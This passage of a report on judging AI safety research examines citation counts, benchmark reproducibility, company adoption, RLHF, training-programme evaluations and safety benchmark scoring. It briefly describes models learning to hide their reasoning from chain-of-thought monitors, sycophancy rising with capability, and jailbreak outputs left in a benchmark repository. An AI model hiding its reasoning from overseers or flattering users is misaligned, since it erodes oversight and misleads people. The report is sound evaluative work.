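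Citation habits also differ within AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences and reports that computer vision had the greatest academic impact of the five subfields compared. If safety articles deal with image recognition more often than AI articles in general do, part of their citation advantage comes from that difference in subject rather than from their focus on safety.

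### Citations go mostly to a few companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities strong in AI. Its dataset contains 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, through a search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". The dataset also includes research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

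A keyword search for safety papers, using words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", removed about half of the collection. An OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers, and sorted these into eight categories, including alignment, privacy and security, and ethics and bias. Each institution received credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If two of four authors were at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

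Across all generative AI research, the companies had less than half as many papers as the universities but far more citations:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

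In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' lead mostly disappears when one counts papers instead of citations, although Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any of the universities. Academics received most of the citations in ethics and bias research.

The true concentration is probably greater than these figures show. They exclude one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations because the collection held only an earlier version, which had no citation data. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. But a company's citations don't all reflect the quality of its research. Researchers who use a company's model in an experiment usually cite the paper that describes it, simply to identify the model. Strauss and colleagues add that academics often work out the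 basic ideas that companies later refine.

They also searched the whole collection for work on risks that matter once a system is in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, copyright violations, and errors in medicine and finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered any of them. After fractional adjustment, the companies had nine papers on medicine and eight on misinformation. Companies and universities together had 22 papers on behaviour such as persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

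A keyword search will have missed papers that used other words. Still, Silva and Oduro used a different method and found very little evidence from deployed systems, so the gap is probably real. The papers on these risks received about 4% and 6% of the citations, the same as their share of papers. Researchers seem to cite such work about as often as any other, but write less of it. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the fact that companies keep the records of how people use their systems. They want outside researchers to have access to those records.

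### Famous authors and working code

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested several factors besides a company's name that might attract citations, using papers that introduced safety benchmarks for language models. They looked for every such paper on three problems released between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 1 November 2024. They found twelve benchmarks on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and six on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The other thirteen were on hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods. They compared the 31 benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same problems, taken from four public reading lists that also included all the benchmarks.

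Chu and colleagues measured influence in citations per day since release, so that older papers would have no advantage, and excluded self-citations. Software scored the quality of each benchmark's code. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, also tried to run the code, with up to four hours for setup and fixing errors. Chu and colleagues kept the better of the two results.

Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without modification. Four had no public code repository, so the figure is 44% among the 27 that had one. Another nine or so ran after repairs. The usual faults were mismatched software library versions and file paths that did not exist on other computers.

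Benchmarks with more prominent authors tended to have more citations. The correlation between citations per day and the h-index of a benchmark's most prominent author was 0.71, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. A single benchmark can raise its author's h-index by at most one, so the correlation is not just the effect of the benchmark's own citations on that index. Benchmarks with code that ran also had more citations than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). Citations had no significant relationship with the code's quality scores or with formal publication of the paper.

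The result for fame is the most convincing, though Chu and colleagues can't tell whether famous authors receive more attention for the same work or do better work. The result for working code rests on a comparison with only about seven benchmarks whose code failed to run, too few to show whether fixing the code would bring more citations. The finding of no relationship with code quality is also uncertain. With 27 repositories, a correlation below about 0.38 would not be statistically significant even in a single test, and Chu and colleagues ran many, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

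When a benchmark's code is poor, two papers that cite it may have run slightly different tests. Some benchmarks stopped working when OpenAI changed its programming library, and two testers repaired them differently. One rewrote the benchmarks' calls to the library, and the other patched the library itself.

### Other weaknesses

A citation may be a criticism or a passing mention. Suppose one paper uses a safety benchmark to test a new model, another argues that the benchmark is invalid, and a third includes it in a list of related work. The benchmark gains three citations, but only one comes from a paper that used it. Chu and colleagues used citations as a proxy for adoption because no central record shows who runs which benchmark.

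Papers on fast-growing topics receive more citations regardless of their quality. Suppose 100 papers on a topic appear in one year, and each paper on it the next year cites ten of them. The older papers receive ten citations each on average if the topic stays the same size, and thirty if it triples. Language model research has grown very quickly, with more than 250,000 papers in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 50,000 of them on safety by Chu and colleagues' count.

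It helps to compare a paper's citation count with those of other papers from the same field and year, but someone has to define the field, and Traag warns that any boundary is artificial. Broad fields mix areas with different citation habits, and narrow ones make the comparison too local to matter. An interpretability paper's count might be outstanding among AI papers in general but ordinary among interpretability papers.

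Indexes also miss much of what safety researchers write. When Strauss and colleagues built their collection, OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to get them from the company's website. Indexes also miss many uses of published research. If an engineer applies a published method and describes it in a blog post or an internal memo, the method's inventors normally gain no citation, even though this kind of use is the most likely to change how a system behaves.

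New work has had little time to collect citations. OpenAlex calculates field-weighted impact from citations in the year of publication and the three years after it, so the figure for a paper published in 2025 will not be complete until the end of 2028, which is too late for a funder deciding whether to renew a two-year grant.

Papers that cite safety research may use it for purposes other than safety. Strauss and colleagues define alignment research to include making systems functional and helpful, and they credit it with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. A paper that uses an alignment method to make a chatbot more capable adds as much to the citation count as one that uses it to prevent harm. Safety research can also help attackers. Chu and colleagues found 940 successful jailbreak responses, including phishing instructions, in the public files of JailbreakBench,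 a widely cited benchmark. The repository had no warning about them.

Authors can inflate their own counts, most simply by citing themselves. Chu and colleagues and the Leiden Ranking both exclude self-citations, but this doesn't remove citations between colleagues who agree to cite one another. Fire and Guestrin also documented a long-term growth in reference lists, which makes each citation weaker evidence of influence. If the average list grows from 20 references to 40, the same number of papers produces twice as many citations without anyone having become more influential.

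Language models sometimes invent references, which is a new problem for citation counts. An invented reference usually has little effect on the counts because an index drops references that match no known paper, although a loose match could credit the wrong one. References to real papers that a model adds and the authors never read are harder to deal with, because an index can't distinguish them from citations by people who learned something from the paper.

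### The case for citations

Citations are easy to look up and exist for tens of thousands of papers, so they are useful for checking whether researchers outside the safety community pay attention to its work. Few AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together, but citing someone takes much less commitment than working with them.

Judging by ETO's figures, a good deal of the attention probably comes from outside the field. About 45,000 safety articles received 28 citations each, or roughly 1.26 million in total. If all of those citations had come from the same articles, each would have had to cite 28 others from a six-year period, which would fill most of an ordinary reference list. This is only a rough argument, because later safety articles must account for some of the total and ETO's definition of safety is broad, but it would still be surprising if safety researchers had produced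 nearly all of the citations.

Very low counts can be informative too. If a paper on a busy topic has no citations after five years, other researchers have probably not built on it in public, though a company may have used it privately. For more important decisions, an evaluator could exclude citations from the authors' collaborators and from safety organisations, then read fifty of the remaining citing papers to see how many used the result. The evaluator would learn far more from this than from the total, though it might take a day or two.

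### Advice on using them

Specialists in research evaluation have mostly advised people to use citation data alongside expert judgement. Journal editors and publishers drafted the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA) in December 2012. It mainly criticises the Journal Impact Factor, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles and began as a tool to help librarians choose which journals to buy. The declaration asks funders and universities not to judge individual papers or people by it, partly because a few papers receive most of a journal's citations. The nearest equivalent to this use of the Impact Factor in AI safety is treating acceptance at NeurIPS as proof that a paper is good.

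The declaration also recommends that funders consider datasets, software, and influence on policy and practice. A safety benchmark that runs at the first attempt would then earn credit even if few people cited it. For researchers, the declaration recommends citing the paper that first reported a result rather than a review. Scientific American's *The Leiden University Ranking* explains that reviews receive more citations on average than ordinary articles, so a survey of safety research can collect citations that should go to the original papers.

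DORA (2024) extended this advice to citation counts and the h-index. It asks evaluators to be clear, transparent, specific, contextual and fair, but gives no simple rule for or against using these metrics. DORA notes that the h-index does not account for age, discipline or career breaks, and that personal and structural biases can affect whom researchers cite. A new safety researcher who spent ten years as a software engineer would score poorly on the h-index, regardless of the quality of their work.

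Hicks, Wouters and three other experts on research evaluation published the *Leiden Manifesto for Research Metrics* in *Nature* in April 2015, setting out ten principles. They warn that data increasingly drive evaluation in place of expert judgement, and they fear that procedures meant to improve research now threaten to damage it. They name research in Spanish on subjects such as local labour law and family care for the elderly among the work that has suffered.

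Citation counts can discourage work on neglected topics in AI safety. If only a dozen people study how to control an untrustworthy model, or how chatbots affect people who grow attached to them, only a dozen people are likely to cite a new paper on the topic. A young researcher whose funder rewards citations would be better off studying jailbreaks, which thousands of people work on.

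## Adoption by developers and governments, and how funders judge results

Adoption is the use of a result by a developer, regulator or other body outside the group that produced it. It is closer to changing what AI systems do than a citation, which shows that another researcher noticed the paper. No index records adoption, so evaluators look for evidence of it in what companies and governments publish.

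### Tracing a method into a company's models

The most useful company documents are the safety frameworks mentioned earlier and system cards, which describe a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. A system card that only mentions a method is weak evidence that the developer used it. Results from applying the method to that model are stronger evidence, and a decision that the developer changed because of those results is stronger still.

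Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to try to catch bad behaviour early. Many safety researchers think developers should avoid rewarding or punishing this reasoning during training, since the model might learn to hide what it is doing. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company ratings, OpenAI reported that its system cards now include tests of how well people can monitor its models' reasoning. It had also discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. It corrected the training and found no clear evidence of damage.

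This is unusually good evidence, because an evaluator can follow the idea through a test to a change in training. But the account comes only from OpenAI, whose own researchers had published on the subject, so the company was partly using its own work. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, endorsed the same principle in the survey. That is uptake by an outsider, but it doesn't show that Z.ai's engineers follow the principle. Google DeepMind's safety framework is a clearer case of outside research shaping a company's rules, because it bases its security levels on a scheme from RAND, an American research institute.

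Companies can also drop what they have adopted. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold" deployment or development if its safeguards fell behind. In the second, it said only that its response might involve a pause, and the latest versions contain no such commitment. An evaluator who read only the first version would credit someone with a policy that no longer exists.

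Most of what evaluators miss happens inside companies. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. If companies withhold research that embarrasses them, they may also say little about a safeguard whose existence implies a problem. Changes in disclosure can also distort measures of adoption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that developers of foundation models (the large models on which other products are built) became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before. Suppose five companies use the same filter and two of them disclose it. If one of those two stops disclosing it, adoption will appear to halve even though all five still use the filter.

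### Laws, official reports and impact case studies

Official reports usually have reference lists, so software can count the research they cite as it does for papers. Laws usually don't, so an evaluator has to find wording or a threshold that matches earlier research and then ask the people who drafted the law where they got it. Citations can also mislead, because an official may decide first and look for a supporting paper afterwards, or may pick up an idea in conversation with a researcher and cite nobody.

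Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) shows the limits of tracing a grant's influence. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had contributed to a competition for AI safety grants that the institute ran in 2015. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later pressed the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for research. An official there had contacted him partly because of an open letter the institute had organised. Open Philanthropy could name the people and the text involved, but it couldn't tell whether the grant competition had played any part. It also suspected a link to a US defence programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence for one.

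The most developed system of impact case studies is the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps decide how much public research money each university receives. In the 2021 exercise, impact outside academia made up 25% of a department's result. Universities submitted case studies of up to five pages that named the research, described the change it led to, and listed corroborating sources. Expert panels graded each one for reach and significance. The rules count preventing harm as an impact, which suits AI safety. To qualify, an impact must be one that would have been significantly smaller, or absent, without the research.

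That last requirement is a counterfactual, but universities only have to argue for it in prose, not measure it. They also choose which cases to submit, so panels don't see the projects that led nowhere. Even excellent case studies therefore can't establish how often research changes policy, only that it sometimes does. The REF also covers only UK universities, and much AI safety research comes from companies and nonprofits that have no reason to write such a case study.

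### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely adopted result of AI safety research, and people still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip in each pair. A second model, called a reward model, learned to give the clips scores that fitted these choices:

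*chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, a person should prefer A about 73% of the time. The simulated robot then practised whatever earned high scores, while people kept comparing new clips. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a general language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the answers it produced, and a reward model learned from the rankings. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method and released it in November 2022. RLHF or a close variant then became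 standard in chat models, so hardly any safety research could score higher on a count of adoption.

The argument that RLHF made models safer is that it gave developers a practical way to make a model refuse dangerous requests and do what its users meant, and gave researchers a working method whose failures they could study. In the 2022 paper, the model trained with RLHF produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful. But it was more toxic than GPT-3 when both were told to be toxic, so RLHF seems to have made the model more obedient rather than more harmless.

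Critics say that RLHF mainly turned an awkward text predictor into a product. They argue that it attracted users and investment and intensified a race between companies, which left less time to solve harder safety problems. Christiano defended the research in 2023, partly by arguing that without it people would have underestimated the models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. Both sides accept that RLHF made models more useful, but they disagree about how much sooner powerful systems arrived because of it and whether an earlier, more gradual start was good.

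Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment. They could take one base model, train one copy with RLHF and another only on written examples, match the two for usefulness, and compare how often each does something harmful. If the RLHF copy did less harm at equal usefulness, the method would have a safety benefit of its own. To judge the acceleration, they would need companies' internal records from 2022 showing what the companies planned to release without RLHF, when, and to how many people. The size of each effect matters because if RLHF cut the harm per conversation by 80% but led to ten times as many conversations, total harm would double. Researchers would then have to weigh the added harm against the good those extra conversations did.

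Some people in the field have generalised this problem with a simple formula:

*impact = adoption × effectiveness*

A safety project can have users, citations and money while its effectiveness is zero, as could happen with the medical chatbot imagined earlier. Unlike the founders of a startup that nobody uses, the people running it get no obvious sign of failure, and their friends may all think they're doing well. If effectiveness is negative, for instance because a test leads a company to release a model it should have held back, wider adoption makes things worse. The formula is crude (a method can help one company and harm another), but it shows why adoption cannot settle the argument about RLHF.

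### Ratings of companies

Published ratings are meant to assess a company's safety practices as a whole, including its research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rated nine AI companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. In the existential safety domain, one indicator tracks whether a company publishes research relevant to extreme risks, and another covers its support for outside researchers. The institute took much of its list of papers from a tracker called AI Lab Watch and added newer work and more companies.

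Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the domains in their areas of expertise. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade. If the experts had weighted the indicators equally, published research would have accounted for a quarter of one of the six domain grades, or about 4% of a company's overall grade.

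Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. (One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required.) In existential safety, the domain that includes research, those three received D+, D+ and D, and every other company failed. Strauss and colleagues found that safety papers from the same three companies were the most cited. The experts evidently didn't think publishing a lot of influential research made a company well prepared for extreme risks. Some objected that interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring detect problems but don't prevent them.

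The ratings have the same weakness as other methods of tracing adoption. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they depend largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The Future of Life Institute admits it has difficulty telling poor practice from poor disclosure and can't verify what companies report. Only five of the nine companies completed its survey, and completing it is one of the ten indicators of information sharing. Another of these indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that opposes such a ban can therefore lose marks regardless of what its products do.

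### How one funder judged a grant

Funders have to judge whether their own money made a difference, which is harder than judging whether the research was good. Open Philanthropy did this more transparently than most in its 2017 review of the grant competition, to which it had contributed $1,186,000. The competition funded 37 projects, which had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended.

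Open Philanthropy judged that its marginal effect on those totals was probably small, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. About eight projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. If the 43 papers were spread evenly over the projects, those eight would account for about nine. Even nine may be too many, because the institute might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. After a year, six of the eight appeared to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

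Open Philanthropy also influenced which projects won. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten of them did, and four received grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but wasn't certain, that these four would not have got through without him. It also became more worried about researchers relabelling work they would have done anyway as AI safety, which can inflate paper counts.

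The review is limited because Open Philanthropy's staff judged projects they hadn't examined in depth, and the institute's staff saw the text before publication. But unlike most claims about growing the field, it separated the grant's effects from what merely happened after it. fundsforNGOs (2025), a news site for charities, summarises the lessons of one large funder, which lists AI safety among the fields where its early grants expanded research communities and led to policy change. The funder may well be right, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the grants.

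In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months, more than thirty times its 2015 contribution. It does not seem to have published a comparable review of that call. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has reviewed a separate call for programmes that help people into high-impact careers, in AI safety and other fields. It estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but called the numbers early and uncertain. The estimate presumably depends mostly on the assumed value of those careers, since nearly all of the benefit lies in the future.

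### What training programmes report

Some of the most quoted impact figures in AI safety come from programmes that train new researchers. MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers for 12 weeks, and most fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. In a post inviting applications for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. It also said that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

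These totals show that others read MATS fellows' research, but not how much MATS contributed to it, since a programme that picks talented people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* offers some evidence that selection matters, because information from fellows' applications helped predict who would publish afterwards. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, a statistical model ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the model was tested on the same small groups used to build it. In the two newest cohorts analysed, the strongest predictor was a score for the applicant's earlier publication record.

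A cohort's age also affects these totals, as it does citation counts generally. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the newest cohort had published, with an average of 2.2 citations, because they had had about six months to publish and be cited. In one cohort from about two years earlier, 31 of 33 had published, with an average of 37.8.

In one MATS alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reported those two answers together, although they are very different. Depending on how non-respondents would have answered, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 36% to about 90%. MATS also reports that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have found another way into the field.

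A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents but did not report a response rate. Its analysts warn that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and advise reading the results as an upper bound on MATS's impact. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills make someone a better researcher, while a stronger CV may only move them ahead of another applicant for the same job.

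### The cost of one more researcher

The AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into short research projects, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. In 2024, Arb's Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many people became safety researchers because of the camp.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three past camps and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or related fields, leaving 8 who had plausibly changed direction, or 7.9% of the 101. They also surveyed participants and received 24 replies, about a tenth of the 249 people who had attended. Four called the camp pivotal, which is 17% of respondents but 1.6% of all participants.

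From this they settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. They assumed 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000. The cost per additional researcher is then the budget divided by the number of people converted:

| Annual budget | If 10% convert | If 5% convert | If 1.6% convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,500 |

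Holton and Yagudin's main cost range is $12,000 to $30,000. They didn't work out costs for the 1.6% rate in the last column, which assumes that the camp changed the direction of nobody who ignored the survey. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the main estimate had no comparison group, and some of the 8 people it counts might have entered the field without the camp. For comparison, a year's grant to help someone retrain in AI safety cost about $53,000.

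Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* measured neither the quality of the researchers nor the value of their work. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and they and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. The assessment discloses all this and is still one of the most informative in the field. In a discussion under it, someone assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of good research, which gives 333 research-years per million dollars. That figure multiplies an uncertain number of people by a guess about their careers, although it looks comparable to estimates for other programmes.

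### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 training programmes, including MATS and the AI Safety Camp, publish about their impact. The specialist used AI tools to find and extract the claims, then checked every figure against the programme's web page. None of the 17 had published results from a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Any programmes that considered what would have happened without them asked participants for their own opinion.

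Only two programmes in the audit gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, said that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or give the number of graduates. The audit covers only what programmes publish, so they may have evidence it doesn't include. Someone replying for MATS said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never released them. Those investigations may have helped the funder, but nobody else can check the reasoning. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application.

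Others who replied challenged the standard. MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner, so a fellow who would have arrived a year later anyway still counts as a success. Programmes also save employers work by screening candidates. Some people think powerful AI is only a few years away, so a trial that gave places to weaker applicants would waste scarce mentors' time. This is a serious objection to randomising places, but not to looking up what happened to past applicants.

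### Comparing applicants near the line

The auditor proposed a method called regression discontinuity. If a programme scores applicants and admits everyone above a line, the people just above and just below it should be nearly identical. A jump at the line in the share who work in AI safety 18 months later would be good evidence that the programme caused it. Much of the information is public, on professional profiles and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on survey responses. The programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way. They should also decide in advance which outcomes to measure, and have someone assess them without knowing who was admitted.

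Small cohorts are the main practical problem. Even a simple comparison needs about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who work in AI safety, and a discontinuity study needs more. Several programmes admit 30 people or fewer at a time, so they would have to pool their data.

The choice of cutoff also matters when comparing applicants just above and just below it. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 received offers. On the largest track, a numerical score decided who reached the last stage, but someone who barely reached it was still unlikely to get a place. If passing this cutoff raised the chance of a place by 10 percentage points, and a place raised the chance of a career in AI safety by 30 points, then people just above and just below the cutoff would differ by only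 3 points (0.10 × 0.30) in their chance of such a career. That difference would be nearly impossible to detect. Comparing the last people to receive offers with the first people on the waiting lists would be better, since mentors ranked their applicants at that stage.

This would measure the effect on borderline applicants, but some replies to the audit argued that programmes exist mainly for their best few participants. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one case might matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and a study of borderline applicants would miss it. The strongest applicants, though, are also the most likely to succeed without help. A funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places still needs the result for borderline applicants.

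Even a well-run study of program applicants leaves out the people they compete with for jobs. If a MATS fellow gets a post that an equally good researcher would otherwise have filled, the field has not grown, even though the fellow has benefited. To check for this, an evaluator would have to ask employers, preferably when they hire the fellow, whom they would have chosen instead.

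## Safety test scores and lower failure rates in the laboratory

Safety tests measure AI systems themselves, while papers, citations and adoption reflect what people do, so test scores come closer to measuring prevented harm. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to score a model on a behaviour people consider relevant to safety, such as refusing to help with a crime. But scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety research, and a model that scores well may still cause harm in use.

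### How answers become a score

A benchmark might contain 200 requests for help with crimes. A researcher sends each request to a model and scores the answers. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key. For longer answers, a second language model often judges whether the answer would help a criminal. If the model is an agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, software can check its actions, such as whether it sent a fraudulent email. A model that helps with 30 of the 200 requests has a failure rate of 15% and a safety score of 85%.

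The scoring rule can matter as much as the model's behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents. One of them, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that attempts a fraud and bungles it counts as safe. In another, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct:

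*F1 = 2 × share caught × share correct ÷ (share caught + share correct)*

A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, it is also right 52.7% of the time, and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five have some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones would instead give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

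### Relative and absolute reductions

To show that a method reduces a failure, researchers usually run a benchmark on a model, apply the method and run the benchmark again. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, for example, report that an automated agent lowered language models' "safety failure rates" on problems such as sycophancy and political bias. Researchers can express a change like this in two ways:

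*absolute reduction = old rate − new rate*

*relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate*

Cutting a failure rate from 40% to 20% and cutting it from 0.4% to 0.2% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the absolute reductions are 20 percentage points and 0.2 points. Over 1,000 dangerous requests, the first means 200 fewer harmful answers and the second means 2 fewer. If a paper says only that a method halved failures, readers can't tell how large the absolute reduction was.

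Detecting rare failures also requires large tests. If a model passes all 100 items on a benchmark, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%.

### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. "Safetywashing" is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The models it tested are now far out of date, but later researchers have built on its approach.

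They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and the same spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

*capabilities score = weight 1 × result on test 1 + … + weight 12 × result on test 12*

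This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

Next they ran the safety benchmarks on the same models, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capabilities rankings. A negative correlation means the more capable models tended to score as less safe. They called a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

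| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work people can't easily check) | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
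| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

(The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one knowledge test, not with the capabilities score.)

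Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Sometimes the link is clear from the questions. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science problems, and Wang and colleagues now use it as a measure of capability. The WMDP result also follows from the design, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is more worrying because the more capable models tended to be worse at disagreeing with users.

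Calibration shows how much depends on the formula. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. RMS calibration error gives both a perfect result. The Brier score, another common measure, adds a term for uncertainty that remains even when confidence matches accuracy:

*Brier score = squared calibration error + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)*

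A lower Brier score is better, and the added term is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. It can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but across different models it mostly measures differences in accuracy.

Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory, which reasons from possible catastrophes to research problems, counterproductive as a guide for safety research. Their data don't support such a broad conclusion. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people like, and a theorist worried about deceptive AI could reasonably object that neither tests for deception.

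The sample was also small. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, so some of the benchmarks in the "low" group may track capability fairly well. Wang and colleagues had this problem themselves. Among seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed worse at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

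### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 capability and safety benchmarks on 53 models and kept 48 for their main analysis. Their results partly confirmed the earlier finding. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models scored worse. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

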